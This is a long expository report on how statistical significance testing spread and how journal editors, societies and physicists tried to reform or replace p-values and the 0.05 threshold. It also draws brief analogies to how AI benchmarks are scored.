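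The decline is not inevitable, however. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) generalizes the model by letting effort also help a lab choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. It changes the formulas for positive results too, so that effort can make a lab miss some true findings and even the most careful lab has a minimum rate of false positives. In one simulation, where the share of true hypotheses rose with effort from 1% towards 25%, effort increased over time and false positives fell close to the minimum, even without replication. When labs got the better hypotheses without any effort, careless methods spread again. Like the coordination model, the revised model has two stable states, one with careful science and one with careless science, and a field's starting point determines which it reaches.

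Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 0.24 and showed no sign of rising, although methodologists had been calling for larger studies since 1962. They call this evidence suggestive, not conclusive. More recently, sample sizes in psychology appear to have grown. Böschen estimates that the median rose from 105 in articles up to 2015 to 190 in later ones. In a study that compares two equal groups, that would raise the power to detect a small effect from roughly 0.17 to 0.28.

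The simulation contains no p-values, only positive and negative results. So the same decline could follow if journals replaced the p-value with another test that careless labs pass more often than careful ones. A better metric may not be enough while careers still depend on the number of positive findings.

### Teaching, software and misunderstanding

Gigerenzer traces the start of George Cobb's circle of teaching and use to psychology textbooks of the 1940s and 1950s. Their writers wanted an objective recipe for telling a real effect from chance, and publishers wanted one recipe per book. Most writers merged Fisher's ideas with those of Neyman and Pearson without telling readers that the two camps disagreed. The 1965 edition of one bestseller listed about 100 authors in its index but left out Neyman and Pearson. Gigerenzer calls the result the "null ritual": test a hypothesis of no difference,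 reject it at the 5% level, and always do this.

Software reinforces the habit. R, a widely used statistics program, prints stars beside small p-values in regression tables unless the user turns them off. But software can't have started the habit, because more than 80% of articles in four leading psychology journals already used significance tests by 1955–56, before researchers had statistical packages.

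If Gigerenzer is right, many researchers don't know that the measure is flawed. He reviewed surveys of 839 academic psychologists and 991 students to see how many believed, wrongly, that a p-value of 0.01 means a 99% chance of getting a significant result again. For example, two sixes in two throws of a die give a p-value of 1/36, or about 0.03, for the hypothesis that the die is fair, but that doesn't mean 97% of later attempts will produce double sixes. Of the psychologists who taught statistics or methodology, 20% held the mistaken belief, as did 39% of other academic psychologists and 66% of students.

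In two of the surveys of academics, only 7% and 10% of those invited replied. Gigerenzer suspects that people with better training were more likely to answer, which would make the true error rates higher. Most of the students (947 of the 991) answered a question about confidence intervals, not p-values, and 755 had not yet taken a course in statistical inference. Their results therefore can't show what statistics courses achieve, but they do show that students make a similar mistake with confidence intervals, the measure many reformers prefer.

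Even critics of significance testing can misinterpret p-values. Ciapponi and colleagues explain a p-value of 0.0001 as a 1 in 10,000 probability that chance caused the observed difference, a misreading that the American Statistical Association (ASA) warns against in its statement on p-values.

Gigerenzer also points to low statistical power. He argues that a purely strategic researcher would design studies with a good chance of reaching significance, and psychologists often don't. Smaldino and McElreath reply in effect that small studies are the best strategy. Suppose an effect is a fifth of a standard deviation and a researcher has 400 participants. One study with all of them has about a 51% chance of a significant result. Ten studies of 40 people have only about a 9% chance each, but together they produce nearly one significant result on average. A researcher who can leave the failures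 unpublished therefore gets more significant results from the ten small studies, so low power is consistent with both Gigerenzer's explanation and the strategic one.

The two may also work together. Smaldino and McElreath observe that the common misunderstandings tend to make positive results easier to get, while misunderstandings that hurt careers are much rarer. Teaching people to interpret p-values correctly would reduce these misunderstandings but wouldn't change the process that favours them. A new method can also become a habit. UC Irvine's talk notice *Has The Replication Crisis Led to Better Methods?* (2025) summarises the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder's argument that recent reforms have created new rituals that do little for good inference.

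### The case for keeping the old measure

Some statisticians deny that the p-value itself is at fault. The ASA president's task force wrote that p-values and significance testing, when "properly applied and interpreted", are important tools that researchers should not abandon (quoted in Higgs, *Thoughts on “The American Statistical Association President’s Task Force Statement”*, 2021). Mayo (2019), in *(Excerpts from) ‘P-Value Thresholds’*, blames the pressure to publish eye-catching claims and warns against scapegoating statistical significance.

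Defenders also point out that courts, doctors and governments must make yes-or-no decisions, and a threshold fixed in advance makes those decisions harder to manipulate later. Formal tests have protected medicine from claims backed only by a doctor's authority. Thresholds were used even earlier in quality control. Gigerenzer notes that Isaac Newton, as master of the Royal Mint, used a statistical test to check the gold in coins but used none in his scientific experiments.

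This defence works better for the p-value than for the habit of treating 0.05 as a verdict on a single study. Trained researchers often misread p-values, so "properly applied and interpreted" is a hard condition to meet. Still, the selection model supports Mayo on one point, since a ban would not remove the pressure to publish positive results.

Accuracy has a similar defence in AI. If a user or a program can easily check every answer, a wrong attempt does little more harm than no attempt, and a score that encourages guessing is reasonable. The same score is a poor way to choose a model for questions whose answers people can't check.

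### How AI evaluation differs from science

Reform is easier in AI than in science because a few companies produce most of the scores that attract attention, whereas science has many thousands of authors. In the coordination model, if seven companies of equal weight made up the whole field, four that switched together would make it worthwhile for the other three to follow. But journals can refuse scientists' papers, while AI companies publish scores on their own websites, and reform is harder when no editor can reject an announcement that leads with accuracy. Wohnig and colleagues complain that developers can highlight the tests on which their models do well, and that no oversight body governs how they report results.

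Companies are also rivals, so they may not all gain from switching together, as the coordination model assumes they would. A new scoring rule for AI can change which company ranks first, which gives the company that leads on accuracy a reason to resist it. This makes agreement harder, but a company that would lead under the new rule has an equally strong reason to promote it. Scientists compete too, but a field has no single ranking by p-value that a reform would overturn.

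AI developers also replace their benchmarks within a few years, whereas the p-value has lasted for a century. SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, stopped separating the best models shortly after its release. This turnover makes reform easier, because the designers of a new benchmark can choose a different scoring rule without making years of old results incomparable. But a reformed benchmark is soon replaced too, and the designers of the next one can return to the old rule. Humanity's Last Exam, which is far newer than SuperGLUE, still gives no credit for "I don't know".

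Accuracy is much easier to understand than a p-value, so reformers of AI evaluation have fewer misconceptions to correct. But that simplicity also makes accuracy hard to replace, because a customer who understands "24% right" may not know what to do with a score of −51.

Reporting both kinds of score takes AI developers very little extra work, since they can calculate both from the same graded answers. Telling the model about the penalty does require another run. Adding a new score is therefore easier than in science, but replacing accuracy is harder, because a company saves almost no work by leaving accuracy out.

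The largest difference from statistics is that AI developers can optimise a model directly against a score. They can compare many versions of a model and keep the one that scores highest, so selection that takes academic generations in Smaldino and McElreath's account can happen within a single project. Wohnig and colleagues cite reports that companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top results on the reasoning test ARC-AGI. Direct optimisation makes reform easier in one important way, because a developer who adopts a new score can change the model through training and selection without waiting for thousands of people to change how they reason.

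The same force makes a flawed new score more dangerous, since developers will exploit its weaknesses even if nobody intends to. They may also train on the test by accident, because public questions get into the training text. Wohnig and colleagues cite audits that found more than 45% overlap on question-answering benchmarks. Penalising errors doesn't solve this problem, because a memorised answer earns full marks under any of the scoring rules.

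## What happened when journal editors told authors to stop relying on p-values?

Journal editors can refuse papers, so they are well placed to solve the coordination problem that keeps p-values in use. Several have tried since the 1980s, with measures ranging from a line of advice in the instructions for authors to an outright ban. Researchers later counted the changes in the published articles and found that authors changed the numbers they reported far more readily than the way they argued from them.

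### Kenneth Rothman's two journals

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman became an assistant editor of the *American Journal of Public Health* in 1984. In letters requesting revisions, he told authors to remove all mention of hypothesis tests and statistical significance. *Should Psychology Abandon p Values and Teach CIs Instead?* (Fidler, 2006) gives the results of a count by Fidler and her colleagues. The share of the journal's articles that relied on p-values alone fell from 63% in 1982 to about 6% in 1986, and the share reporting confidence intervals (CIs) rose from 10% to 54%.

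The share of articles that relied on p-values alone fell by 57 percentage points, but the share with intervals rose by only 44, so the share with neither grew from about 27% to about 40%. Unless the journal had started accepting more purely descriptive papers, some authors must have deleted their p-values without replacing them.

The team read 594 of the journal's articles from 1982 to 2000. Very few authors who reported confidence intervals mentioned them when discussing their results.

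Rothman later founded the journal *Epidemiology*, which had a stricter rule. He advised authors to leave out significance tests because "we do not publish them at all". In 2000, more than 90% of its articles reported intervals and none contained a p-value.

The habit continued after his editorship ended. In 2014, under a different editor, 79% of the journal's abstracts that reported statistical results gave intervals without any explicit significance test, compared with 48% at the *American Journal of Epidemiology*. *Exploring the proper use of p-values and confidence intervals* (Hunter, Russell and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 64 papers published in 2022 in *Epidemiology* and two other leading journals in the field. It found no outright misinterpretations of p-values or intervals, but some authors still sorted results into "significant" and "non-significant", and some said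 too little about what their intervals meant.

It is less clear that the reform changed how epidemiologists analyse their data. In *Trends in the Distribution of P Values in Epidemiology Journals*, Ackley, Andrews and colleagues collected about 25,000 p-values from abstracts in four journals between 2000 and 2024, including some they calculated from confidence intervals. The share of p-values just below 0.05 fell over that period. They attribute this to higher statistical power rather than to less p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a significant result).

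### Geoffrey Loftus at *Memory & Cognition*

Loftus edited *Memory & Cognition* from 1994 to 1997. He strongly encouraged his alternatives to significance tests but didn't require them for publication. Gigerenzer describes the trouble Loftus had with reluctant authors.

Researchers later examined 696 of the journal's articles from before, during and after his term. The share whose figures had error bars, the lines that mark the uncertainty around an average, reached 47% under Loftus and then declined. Nearly all the articles in each period used significance tests, and authors who drew error bars rarely used them to interpret their results. Geoff Cumming, a psychologist who worked on the count, says in Social Science Space's *Paper Opening Science to the New Statistics Proves Its Import* (2024) that Loftus's changes "did not stick after his departure". The researchers also emailed authors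 whose papers Loftus had accepted, and found some support for his policy but also loyalty to the usual tests.

The Psychonomic Society, which owns the journal, tried again in November 2012 with statistical guidelines for all its journals. At *Memory & Cognition*, the share of papers with confidence intervals around averages rose from 15% in 2013 to 22% in 2015. In 2015, 30% of its papers still gave no measure of variability.

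The share of papers reporting effect sizes rose from 61% to 70% across the society's journals. It also rose from 58% to 71% at the *Quarterly Journal of Experimental Psychology*, which had no such guidelines, so the guidelines may not explain the increase. They may have had more effect on the use of power analysis, in which researchers calculate in advance how many participants they need. The share of papers with a power analysis rose from 5% to 11% in the society's journals and stayed at 2% in the other journal.

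### The medical editors' joint advice

In 1988 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals adopt, asked authors to report measures of uncertainty such as confidence intervals and to "avoid relying solely on statistical hypothesis testing". Authors could still report p-values if they included these measures too.

*The null hypothesis significance test in health sciences research (1995-2006)* (Silva-Ayçaguer, Suárez-Gil and Fernández-Somoano, 2010) measured the uptake in six journals, three in English and three in Spanish. Five had formally endorsed the committee's guidelines. The table covers 869 articles that used p-values, confidence intervals or both.

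| Share of articles | 1995–96 | 2000–01 | 2005–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-values only | 41% | 38% | 21% |
| P-values and intervals | 49% | 51% | 65% |
| Intervals only | 10% | 11% | 14% |
| "Significance fallacy" | 80% | 78% | 70% |

Most authors who took the advice added intervals but kept p-values, as we would expect from the coordination model. The last row counts articles that treated a result as important just because it was statistically significant. The reviewers counted phrases such as "a significant effect" as evidence of this, so the row includes articles by authors who may have understood the difference between significance and importance but worded it loosely. Even so, the last row changed very little compared with the first.

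Uptake also varied by specialty. Over the whole period, 52% of articles in the two clinical journals used p-values alone, compared with 18% in the two public health and epidemiology journals, Rothman's own field.

In a much larger study, *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of randomized controlled trials, 1975–2021*, Stang and Rothman (2023) used a computer program to search 385,867 abstracts of medical trials. Among those that reported any statistical inference, the share with a confidence interval rose from 0.5% in 1975 to 29% in 2021. The rise was gradual, from 2.6% in the late 1980s to 6.9% in the early 1990s and 10.7% in the late 1990s, with no jump attributable to the 1988 recommendation. In 2015–2021, 77% still used the language of significance, and 21% used it without giving a p-value or an interval.

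Rothman had campaigned for intervals for more than 40 years by then, but his views probably didn't affect the counts much, since the program made only 18 errors in the 720 classifications that Stang checked by hand. The main limitation is that abstracts are short. Intervals are more common in full articles, and Fidler reports that about 85% of the 2003 articles in ten leading medical journals contained them.

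Journals in the same specialty can differ widely. *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of major HIV and AIDS journals* (2025) covers ten journals from 2017 to 2022. Confidence intervals appeared in 52% of the abstracts with statistical results, but in 89% of those in *The Lancet HIV*, whose abstracts were also the most likely to give an exact p-value. In cancer research, *Reporting of Statistical Inference in Abstracts of Major Cancer Journals* (Stang and Schmidt, 2022) reports that intervals were more common in journals that required authors to follow reporting guidelines.

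### The ban at *Basic and Applied Social Psychology*

David Trafimow announced in 2014, in his first editorial for *Basic and Applied Social Psychology*, that the journal would no longer require significance tests. He told Scientific American that researchers did not heed the warning (*Scientists Perturbed by Loss of Stat Tools to Sift Research Fudge*), so in February 2015 he and his associate editor, Michael Marks, banned the tests. According to the article, this was apparently the first such ban by a scientific journal, though *Epidemiology* had long refused to print significance tests.

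The new ban went further than Rothman's rule because it covered confidence intervals too. The editors offered no general replacement. They asked for effect sizes, other descriptive statistics and larger samples, and said they would decide case by case whether to accept Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior probabilities. Steven Goodman, a biostatistician at Stanford University, objected that a journal should replace any tool it takes away with something more meaningful.

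Rhodes (2015) explains in *Liberating, or locking away, our best tools?* that authors could still submit papers with p-values but had to remove them before publication. An author could therefore run the usual tests, use them to decide what to claim, and then delete the p-values.

Fricker, Burke and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Statistical Analyses Used in Basic and Applied Social Psychology*, reviewed the 31 papers that the journal published in 2016. In seven of them, the authors judged results by Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). A reader who knows d and the size of the groups can work out the p-value. For two equal groups with n people in total, the test statistic is

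t = d√n / 2,

and the result is significant at the 0.05 level when t is above roughly 2. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small and a d of 0.5 medium. In a study of 64 people, a d of 0.5 is just significant, but a d of 0.2 needs about 390 people.

The seven papers contained 64 values of d, and half were not significant. Nearly all the values of 0.5 or more were significant, and none below 0.2 were. Of the 29 small effects in between, 20 were not significant. Without a measure of uncertainty, readers can't tell which of these small effects could easily be due to chance.

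Some authors claimed more than their data supported. In one paper, students who received a brief psychological intervention earned slightly higher grades than a control group (d = 0.24, p = 0.064). Its authors concluded that such interventions "can yield significant effects in educational contexts".

Another paper, on protests and beliefs about justice, had 20 regression coefficients, which estimate how one variable changes with another. Thirteen were not significant, yet the authors described at least five of those as real effects. The paper's title states one of them, that the effect of reading about a protest depends on how far people identify with the protesters. The estimate was 0.10 with a standard error of 0.08, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.26.

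A few papers still contained p-values, and one used a "c-value", which Fricker and colleagues recognised as a p-value under another name.

The review doesn't prove that the ban made authors exaggerate more. Fricker and colleagues did not examine earlier papers for comparison, and they chose papers whose statistics were easy to check. They also judged overstatement mostly by the 0.05 threshold, which the editors had rejected and which separates p-values as similar as 0.049 and 0.064. Their complaint that readers lost information is better supported, because only two of the papers gave the standard errors of their regression coefficients, which readers need to calculate intervals for themselves.

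Trafimow was still the editor several years later, according to MDWiki's article *Basic and Applied Social Psychology*. It's unclear how strictly the journal has applied the ban since 2016.

### *Psychological Science* after 2014

In January 2014 *Psychological Science*, a leading psychology journal, introduced several changes at once. Its editor, Eric Eich, recommended effect sizes and confidence intervals in place of significance tests. Authors had to tick boxes confirming that they had explained how they chose their sample size and which data they had left out. They could also earn a badge, printed on the article, for sharing their data or materials, or for registering a plan of the study in advance (preregistration).

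*The influence of journal submission guidelines on authors' reporting of statistics* (Giofrè, Cumming and colleagues, 2017) compared *Psychological Science* with the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, whose editors and instructions did not change in these years. The first two columns of figures give the share of articles in 2013 and 2015. The last column gives *Psychological Science*'s change minus the comparison journal's, in percentage points.

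| Practice | *Psychological Science* | Comparison journal | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses significance testing | 99% → 96% | 100% → 100% | −3 |
| Reports a confidence interval | 28% → 70% | 26% → 52% | +16 |
| Interprets a confidence interval | 2% → 6% | 9% → 3% | +10 |
| Explains the sample size | 5% → 43% | 7% → 48% | −3 |
| Explains which data it excluded | 12% → 65% | 32% → 46% | +39 |
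| Says that data are available | 3% → 39% | 1% → 2% | +35 |
| Preregistered | 0% → 2% | 0% → 4% | −2 |

The use of intervals rose by 42 points at *Psychological Science*, but it also rose by 26 points at a comparison journal with no new rule. Explanations of sample size improved equally at both journals. Some authors at the comparison journal may have adopted these practices because of the new rules at *Psychological Science*, in which case the last column understates the rules' effect. The 10-point difference for interpreting intervals is based on a handful of papers and comes mostly from a fall at the comparison journal.

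The rules had their clearest effect on data sharing. The figures in the table include papers whose authors only promised to send data on request, and such promises often aren't kept. But when Giofrè and colleagues counted only papers whose raw data were in a repository or on the publisher's site, the share still rose from 0.9% to 34.3%, compared with a rise from 0 to 2% at the other journal. The growth then stopped, at 38% in 2016 by the count that includes promises.

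Cumming had a stake in the result, since Eich had invited him to write the tutorial that taught the journal's authors to use intervals. Even so, the study found that significance testing remained almost universal and that only about ten articles in 2015 explicitly interpreted an interval. Giofrè, Boedker and colleagues (2022) examined both journals again for 2016 to 2020 and found that most practices had improved, but the interpretation of intervals had not.

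In 2014, *Psychological Science* recommended that authors move away from significance tests. By 2019 it was running submitted papers through StatCheck, a program that looks for inconsistencies between p-values and the other figures in a test (*2019 Submission Guidelines*, 2019).

An earlier episode at the same journal shows that authors will also adopt a bad replacement. In 2005 its editors endorsed a new statistic called p-rep, which was meant to give the probability that a finding would replicate. Most authors in the journal started using it, but it drew heavy criticism and they abandoned it within a few years.

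### Why authors printed intervals and ignored them

In all these journals, authors followed the wording of the reform more than its purpose. They did so because an editor can see at a glance whether a paper contains a confidence interval, but has to read closely to judge whether the author has used it. Authors who want to satisfy the editor with the least effort will add the interval and leave the discussion unchanged.

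*The reporting of p values, confidence intervals and statistical significance* examined articles from 1997 to 2017 in the journal *Preventive Veterinary Medicine*. Authors who did interpret their confidence intervals mostly used them as significance tests.

Many people also don't know what else to do with an interval. Fidler and her colleagues asked 180 Australian students of psychology and ecology to pick the right description of an interval from a list, and only 22% chose the correct answer, plausible values for the population average. Only 16% knew that intervals get narrower as samples get larger. These were first- and second-year students rather than working researchers, but Fidler reasonably concludes that reformers had promoted intervals, and in some fields imposed them, without first checking that people would understand them better than p-values.

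The counts may make compliance look more superficial than it was. Giofrè and colleagues credited authors with interpreting an interval only if they did so explicitly, and they admit that this is hard to judge. An author who wrote more cautiously because an interval was wide, but didn't say so, would not be counted.

AI developers could comply with a new scoring rule just as superficially, by printing the new score in an appendix while still choosing and advertising models by accuracy.

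### How much of the change did the editors cause?

Few editors impose such rules. *Journals' instructions to authors* (2019), a survey across scientific disciplines, found that 3% of journals recommended confidence intervals and 0.3% required them. The journals that researchers have studied were led by committed reformers, so a rule might achieve less under a less committed editor.

Authors also choose where to submit. Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers a year, of which 100 use intervals. A journal that publishes 100 papers a year could fill every issue with them and report complete success without changing anyone's practice. This could most easily have happened at *Epidemiology*, a new journal with a known policy, because authors who wanted to report p-values could go elsewhere. Loftus's influence at *Memory & Cognition* also showed mainly in the articles he accepted himself, and the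 researchers found little sign of it in 309 articles from other psychology journals.

Selection is a weaker explanation for Rothman's results at the *American Journal of Public Health*. He made his demands in letters to authors who had already submitted their papers, and sole reliance on p-values almost vanished within two years. Medicine's general move towards intervals was far too slow to account for that. The use of error bars fell after Loftus left, which also suggests that his encouragement had some effect. For *Psychological Science*, the comparison journal provides fairly strong evidence that the reforms increased data sharing, but much weaker evidence that they increased the use of intervals.

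None of these studies assigned journals to rules at random, and Giofrè and colleagues describe theirs as correlational, so the size of the effect is uncertain except where the change was very large and fast. It is still reasonable to believe that editors can change what authors report.

### Why some changes lasted

Rothman required authors to remove p-values to be published, whereas Loftus only encouraged it, which probably explains much of the difference in their results. But enforcement isn't the whole explanation, because the medical editors' committee only gave advice and confidence intervals still kept spreading in medicine for decades.

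Medical authors had less to gain by submitting elsewhere, because many leading journals, including the *British Medical Journal*, moved towards confidence intervals at about the same time. They also had help from Martin Gardner and Douglas Altman, who noticed that most statistics textbooks did not explain how to calculate these intervals and in 1989 published one that did, with accompanying software. Fidler points out that psychologists had no comparable books until the early 2000s.

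Psychology's reformers mostly worked alone. Besides Loftus, Fidler names Philip Kendall at the *Journal of Consulting and Clinical Psychology* and Bruce Thompson at *Educational and Psychological Measurement*. Kendall had little success, and nobody had measured Thompson's results when Fidler wrote. Any change they achieved largely did not spread to other journals.

The alternatives available to authors also mattered. Rothman's authors could replace a p-value with a confidence interval calculated from the same data, which still let readers judge the uncertainty. Trafimow and Marks banned both, and at least one author responded by reinventing the p-value.

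These explanations overlap, and there are too few cases to separate them. Medicine had joint action, textbooks and an accepted substitute at the same time, so nobody can say how much any one of them would have changed alone.

Editors are still trying to encourage change without requiring it. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* (November 2026) urged authors and reviewers at the journal *Ecology and Evolution* to stop dividing results into significant and non-significant. It provided a reading list but set no requirement, which is close to what Loftus tried in 1994.

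## What did society statements, petitions and stricter thresholds change?

A professional society can address a whole field, not just the researchers who submit to one journal, but it can't enforce its advice as an editor can by rejecting papers. Between 2016 and 2021, statisticians and other scientists issued an official statement, an editorial, a petition, two rival proposals about the 0.05 threshold and a task force report. P-values are more common in biomedical papers now than when these efforts began. Particle physics and genetics adopted far stricter thresholds, but they started earlier and for their own reasons.

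### Six principles and a disputed editorial

The American Statistical Association (ASA) published its statement on p-values in March 2016. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* reprints the six principles, which in plainer words are:

1. A p-value can indicate how badly the data fit a particular statistical model.
2. It does not give the probability that a hypothesis is true, or that chance alone produced the data.
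3. Nobody should base a scientific conclusion or a policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.
4. Researchers need to report their analyses fully, including those that did not reach significance.
5. A p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect.
6. By itself, it is not a good measure of the evidence for or against a hypothesis.

In 2019, Ronald Wasserstein, the ASA's executive director, and two co-authors told researchers to stop using the threshold, which the ASA itself had not done. Their advice on the term "statistically significant", in an editorial for *The American Statistician*, an ASA journal, was "don't say it and don't use it". They also opposed sorting results into three or more groups rather than two. The editorial introduced a special issue of 43 papers on what to do instead.

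Many readers mistook the editorial for ASA policy. According to Mayo (2026), in *Comments on “The ASA p-value statement 10 years on”*, Karen Kafadar, then the ASA's president, called the mistake understandable because an ASA official had co-written the editorial, and she appointed a task force to clear it up. In its one-page report, published in 2021, the task force defended p-values and significance tests, if researchers apply and interpret them properly, as among the best understood procedures in statistics (Mayo, 2026).

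The 2016 statement and the 2021 report are compatible, because the ASA had objected only to relying on a threshold by itself. But a journal editor looking for instructions could now cite the ASA's executive director to support dropping significance tests, or its president's task force to support keeping them.

### Retiring the word "significant"

More than 800 scientists signed *Retire statistical significance*, which Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane published in *Nature* in March 2019. Its main example was a pair of studies on anti-inflammatory drugs and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Both estimated that the drugs raised the risk by 20%. In the earlier study, the 95% confidence interval ran from a 9% to a 33% increase (p = 0.0003). In the later, less precise one, it ran from a 3% decrease to a 48% increase (p = 0.091). The researchers on the later study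 reported no association and said that their results conflicted with the earlier ones, although the two estimates were identical.

Significance testing often produces such false conflicts. If two studies of a real effect each have an 80% chance of reaching significance, the chance that exactly one does is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. Misreading non-significant results as showing no meaningful effect is still common in papers, as Times Higher Education's *‘Flawed’ use of non-significant data ‘killing further research’* (2026) reported in August.

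Amrhein, Greenland and McShane asked researchers to report p-values exactly, discuss the whole range of values in the confidence interval, and stop classifying results as either significant or not significant. They did not want to ban p-values, and they accepted thresholds for some practical decisions, such as quality control in a factory.

Mayo replies that a researcher who gives up all thresholds can no longer test anything. To test a claim, a researcher must be able to say that some results will not count as evidence for it. Without such a line, she argues, no one could say that an effect had failed to replicate. She compares p-value reasoning to a proof by contradiction. The researcher assumes that the effect is a fluke, works out what data to expect, and rejects the assumption if the actual data fit it badly enough.

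This is a good argument for fixing a threshold in advance when a study is meant to test a claim. It doesn't show that the threshold should be 0.05, or that a study that only estimates the size of a risk needs one at all. In the heart example, a threshold led the later researchers to report a disagreement that didn't exist.

### A stricter threshold, or one chosen for each study

In *Redefine statistical significance* (2018), Daniel Benjamin and 71 co-authors proposed a smaller change. They wanted to lower the default p-value threshold for claims of new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005 and call results between the two "suggestive". They argued that a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence because, under several plausible assumptions, data that give exactly 0.05 are only about 2.5 to 3.4 times as probable if there is a real effect as if there is none. Data that give 0.005 are about 14 to 26 times as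 probable. In replication projects in psychology and experimental economics, findings with original p-values below 0.005 had replicated about twice as often as those between 0.005 and 0.05.

The 1,000 teaching methods from the start of this reference, of which 100 work, show both the benefit and the price.

| Threshold | Useful methods detected | False alarms | Share of significant results that are false |
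|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 0.005, studies of the same size | 50 | 4.5 | 8% |
| 0.005, studies 70% larger | 80 | 4.5 | 5% |

Without more participants, researchers would miss half of the useful methods instead of a fifth. Keeping the original statistical power would take about 70% more participants, so a lab with a fixed budget could run only about 60% as many studies.

In *Justify Your Alpha* (2018), whose title uses the statistical term for the threshold, Daniël Lakens and 87 co-authors objected that a stricter threshold requires larger samples. They feared that labs would run fewer replications to compensate. They also argued that no single threshold suits all research, because the harm done by a false alarm and by a missed effect varies from study to study. A chemist screening thousands of compounds for a cheap follow-up test can tolerate far more false alarms than a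 regulator approving a drug. So they asked researchers to choose a threshold for each study and defend it before collecting data.

Their logic also applies to the error penalty for AI models, which should depend on how much harm a wrong answer does. Both approaches share a practical drawback. If every paper uses a different threshold, readers have to judge each justification, and authors who want a lenient threshold can usually think of a reason for it. A common threshold is cruder but much easier to enforce.

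Neither proposal deals with researchers who look at their data repeatedly. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies in which there was no effect and the researcher checked the results up to 100 times, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05. They found that 37.6% of the studies ended in a false positive. A threshold of 0.005 would lower that figure, but the true error rate would still be well above 0.005.

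### P-values kept spreading

The largest study of how p-value use has changed is a 2026 preprint by Choi and colleagues, which Patra and Jha cite as an update of an earlier study by the same group. Choi and colleagues searched 22.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and 6.4 million full articles in its companion archive, PubMed Central. Between 1990 and 2025, the share of full articles with at least one p-value rose from 5.2% to 53.3%, and the median number of p-values in such an article rose from two to seven. Every year since 1998, between 94% and 98% of the papers that reported p-values had at least one at or below 0.05.

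Most of the growth in the share of abstracts reporting p-values came before the reformers' campaign. *Evolution of Reporting P Values in the Biomedical Literature, 1990-2015* (Chavalarias et al., 2016) found p-values in 7.3% of abstracts from 1990 and 15.6% of those from 2014. Choi and colleagues' figure for 2025 is 18.3%. The two collections differ slightly, but roughly three quarters of the rise had happened by 2014. The rise in full articles is harder to interpret because the archive opened only in 2000 and its mix of journals has changed.

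General science journals changed in the same direction. *P values in display items are ubiquitous and almost invariably significant* counted 430 p-values in figures and tables from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* in 1997 and 2,112 in 2017.

None of this shows what effect the statements had, because the ASA addressed everyone at once, leaving no similar group of unreached authors for comparison. Without the campaign, p-values might have spread even faster, or just as fast. Researchers studying *Psychological Science* could at least compare it with another journal.

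The counts also don't measure whether authors did what the reformers asked. An author who follows the ASA's fourth principle will report every p-value, including the large ones, which can raise the count. It isn't surprising that nearly every paper has at least one significant result. If a paper contains seven independent tests, each with an even chance of reaching significance, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1/2)⁷, or more than 99%.

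The figures for exact p-values are more informative, because almost everyone in the debate wants authors to write "p = 0.03" instead of "p < 0.05". In PubMed abstracts, the share of reported p-values that were exact rose from 17.6% in 1990 to 51.1% in 2015. It then stopped rising and was 49.8% in 2025. The ASA's statement can hardly have caused the halt, but it clearly didn't keep the share rising.

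Smaller studies are consistent with this. *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts* found that the share of HIV journal abstracts reporting confidence intervals rose steadily from 11% in 1988 to 56% in 2022. The rise began long before the ASA acted. *Conclusions reported in European Orthodontic Congress poster abstracts* found no decline over ten years in the share of authors who based their conclusions on p-values. Only 10.7% of the abstracts with statistical tests gave a confidence interval.

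The statements may have had effects that these counts miss, such as more cautious wording. They clearly had at least one effect, since the editorial in *Ecology and Evolution* is based on the ASA's principles, though it came ten years after them. Jason Fisher, the editor who wrote it, searched Wiley's journals and found 867,449 uses of "statistically significant" since 2020. He gives no earlier count, but the term is clearly still widely used.

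### How particle physics came to five sigma

Physicists state how surprising a result is in standard deviations, written as sigma. Five sigma corresponds to a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, roughly the chance of correctly guessing 22 coin tosses in a row (Lyons, 2023, *Five sigma revisited*).

The threshold goes back to a calculation by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld. In the 1960s physicists looked for new particles by plotting the combined masses of particles produced in collisions. A new particle would show up as a bump in the plot, but so would a chance cluster of events. In *Are There Any Far-Out Mesons or Baryons?*, Rosenfeld (1968) estimated how many chance bumps his colleagues could expect to see.

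1. Laboratories around the world measured about 2 million collisions a year.
2. Each collision allowed several combinations of particles, for a total of about 35 million masses.
3. A typical plot used 2,500 of them, which made about 15,000 plots a year.
4. Each plot had at least 10 places where a chance bump could mislead someone, so there were at least 150,000 potential false discoveries a year.

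The rest follows from the normal distribution.

| Size of bump | Chance in any one place | Expected false bumps a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 1 in 740 | about 200 |
| 4 sigma | 1 in 32,000 | about 5 |
| 5 sigma | 1 in 3.5 million | about 0.04, or one in 23 years |

Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly five sigma. He said experimenters could publish smaller bumps, but only as a call to repeat the experiment. He backed up the arithmetic with a test by his colleague Gerry Lynch, who used a computer program to hide a physicist's real plot among 100 random ones. People in the corridor who were asked to pick the most surprising plot often chose a random one.

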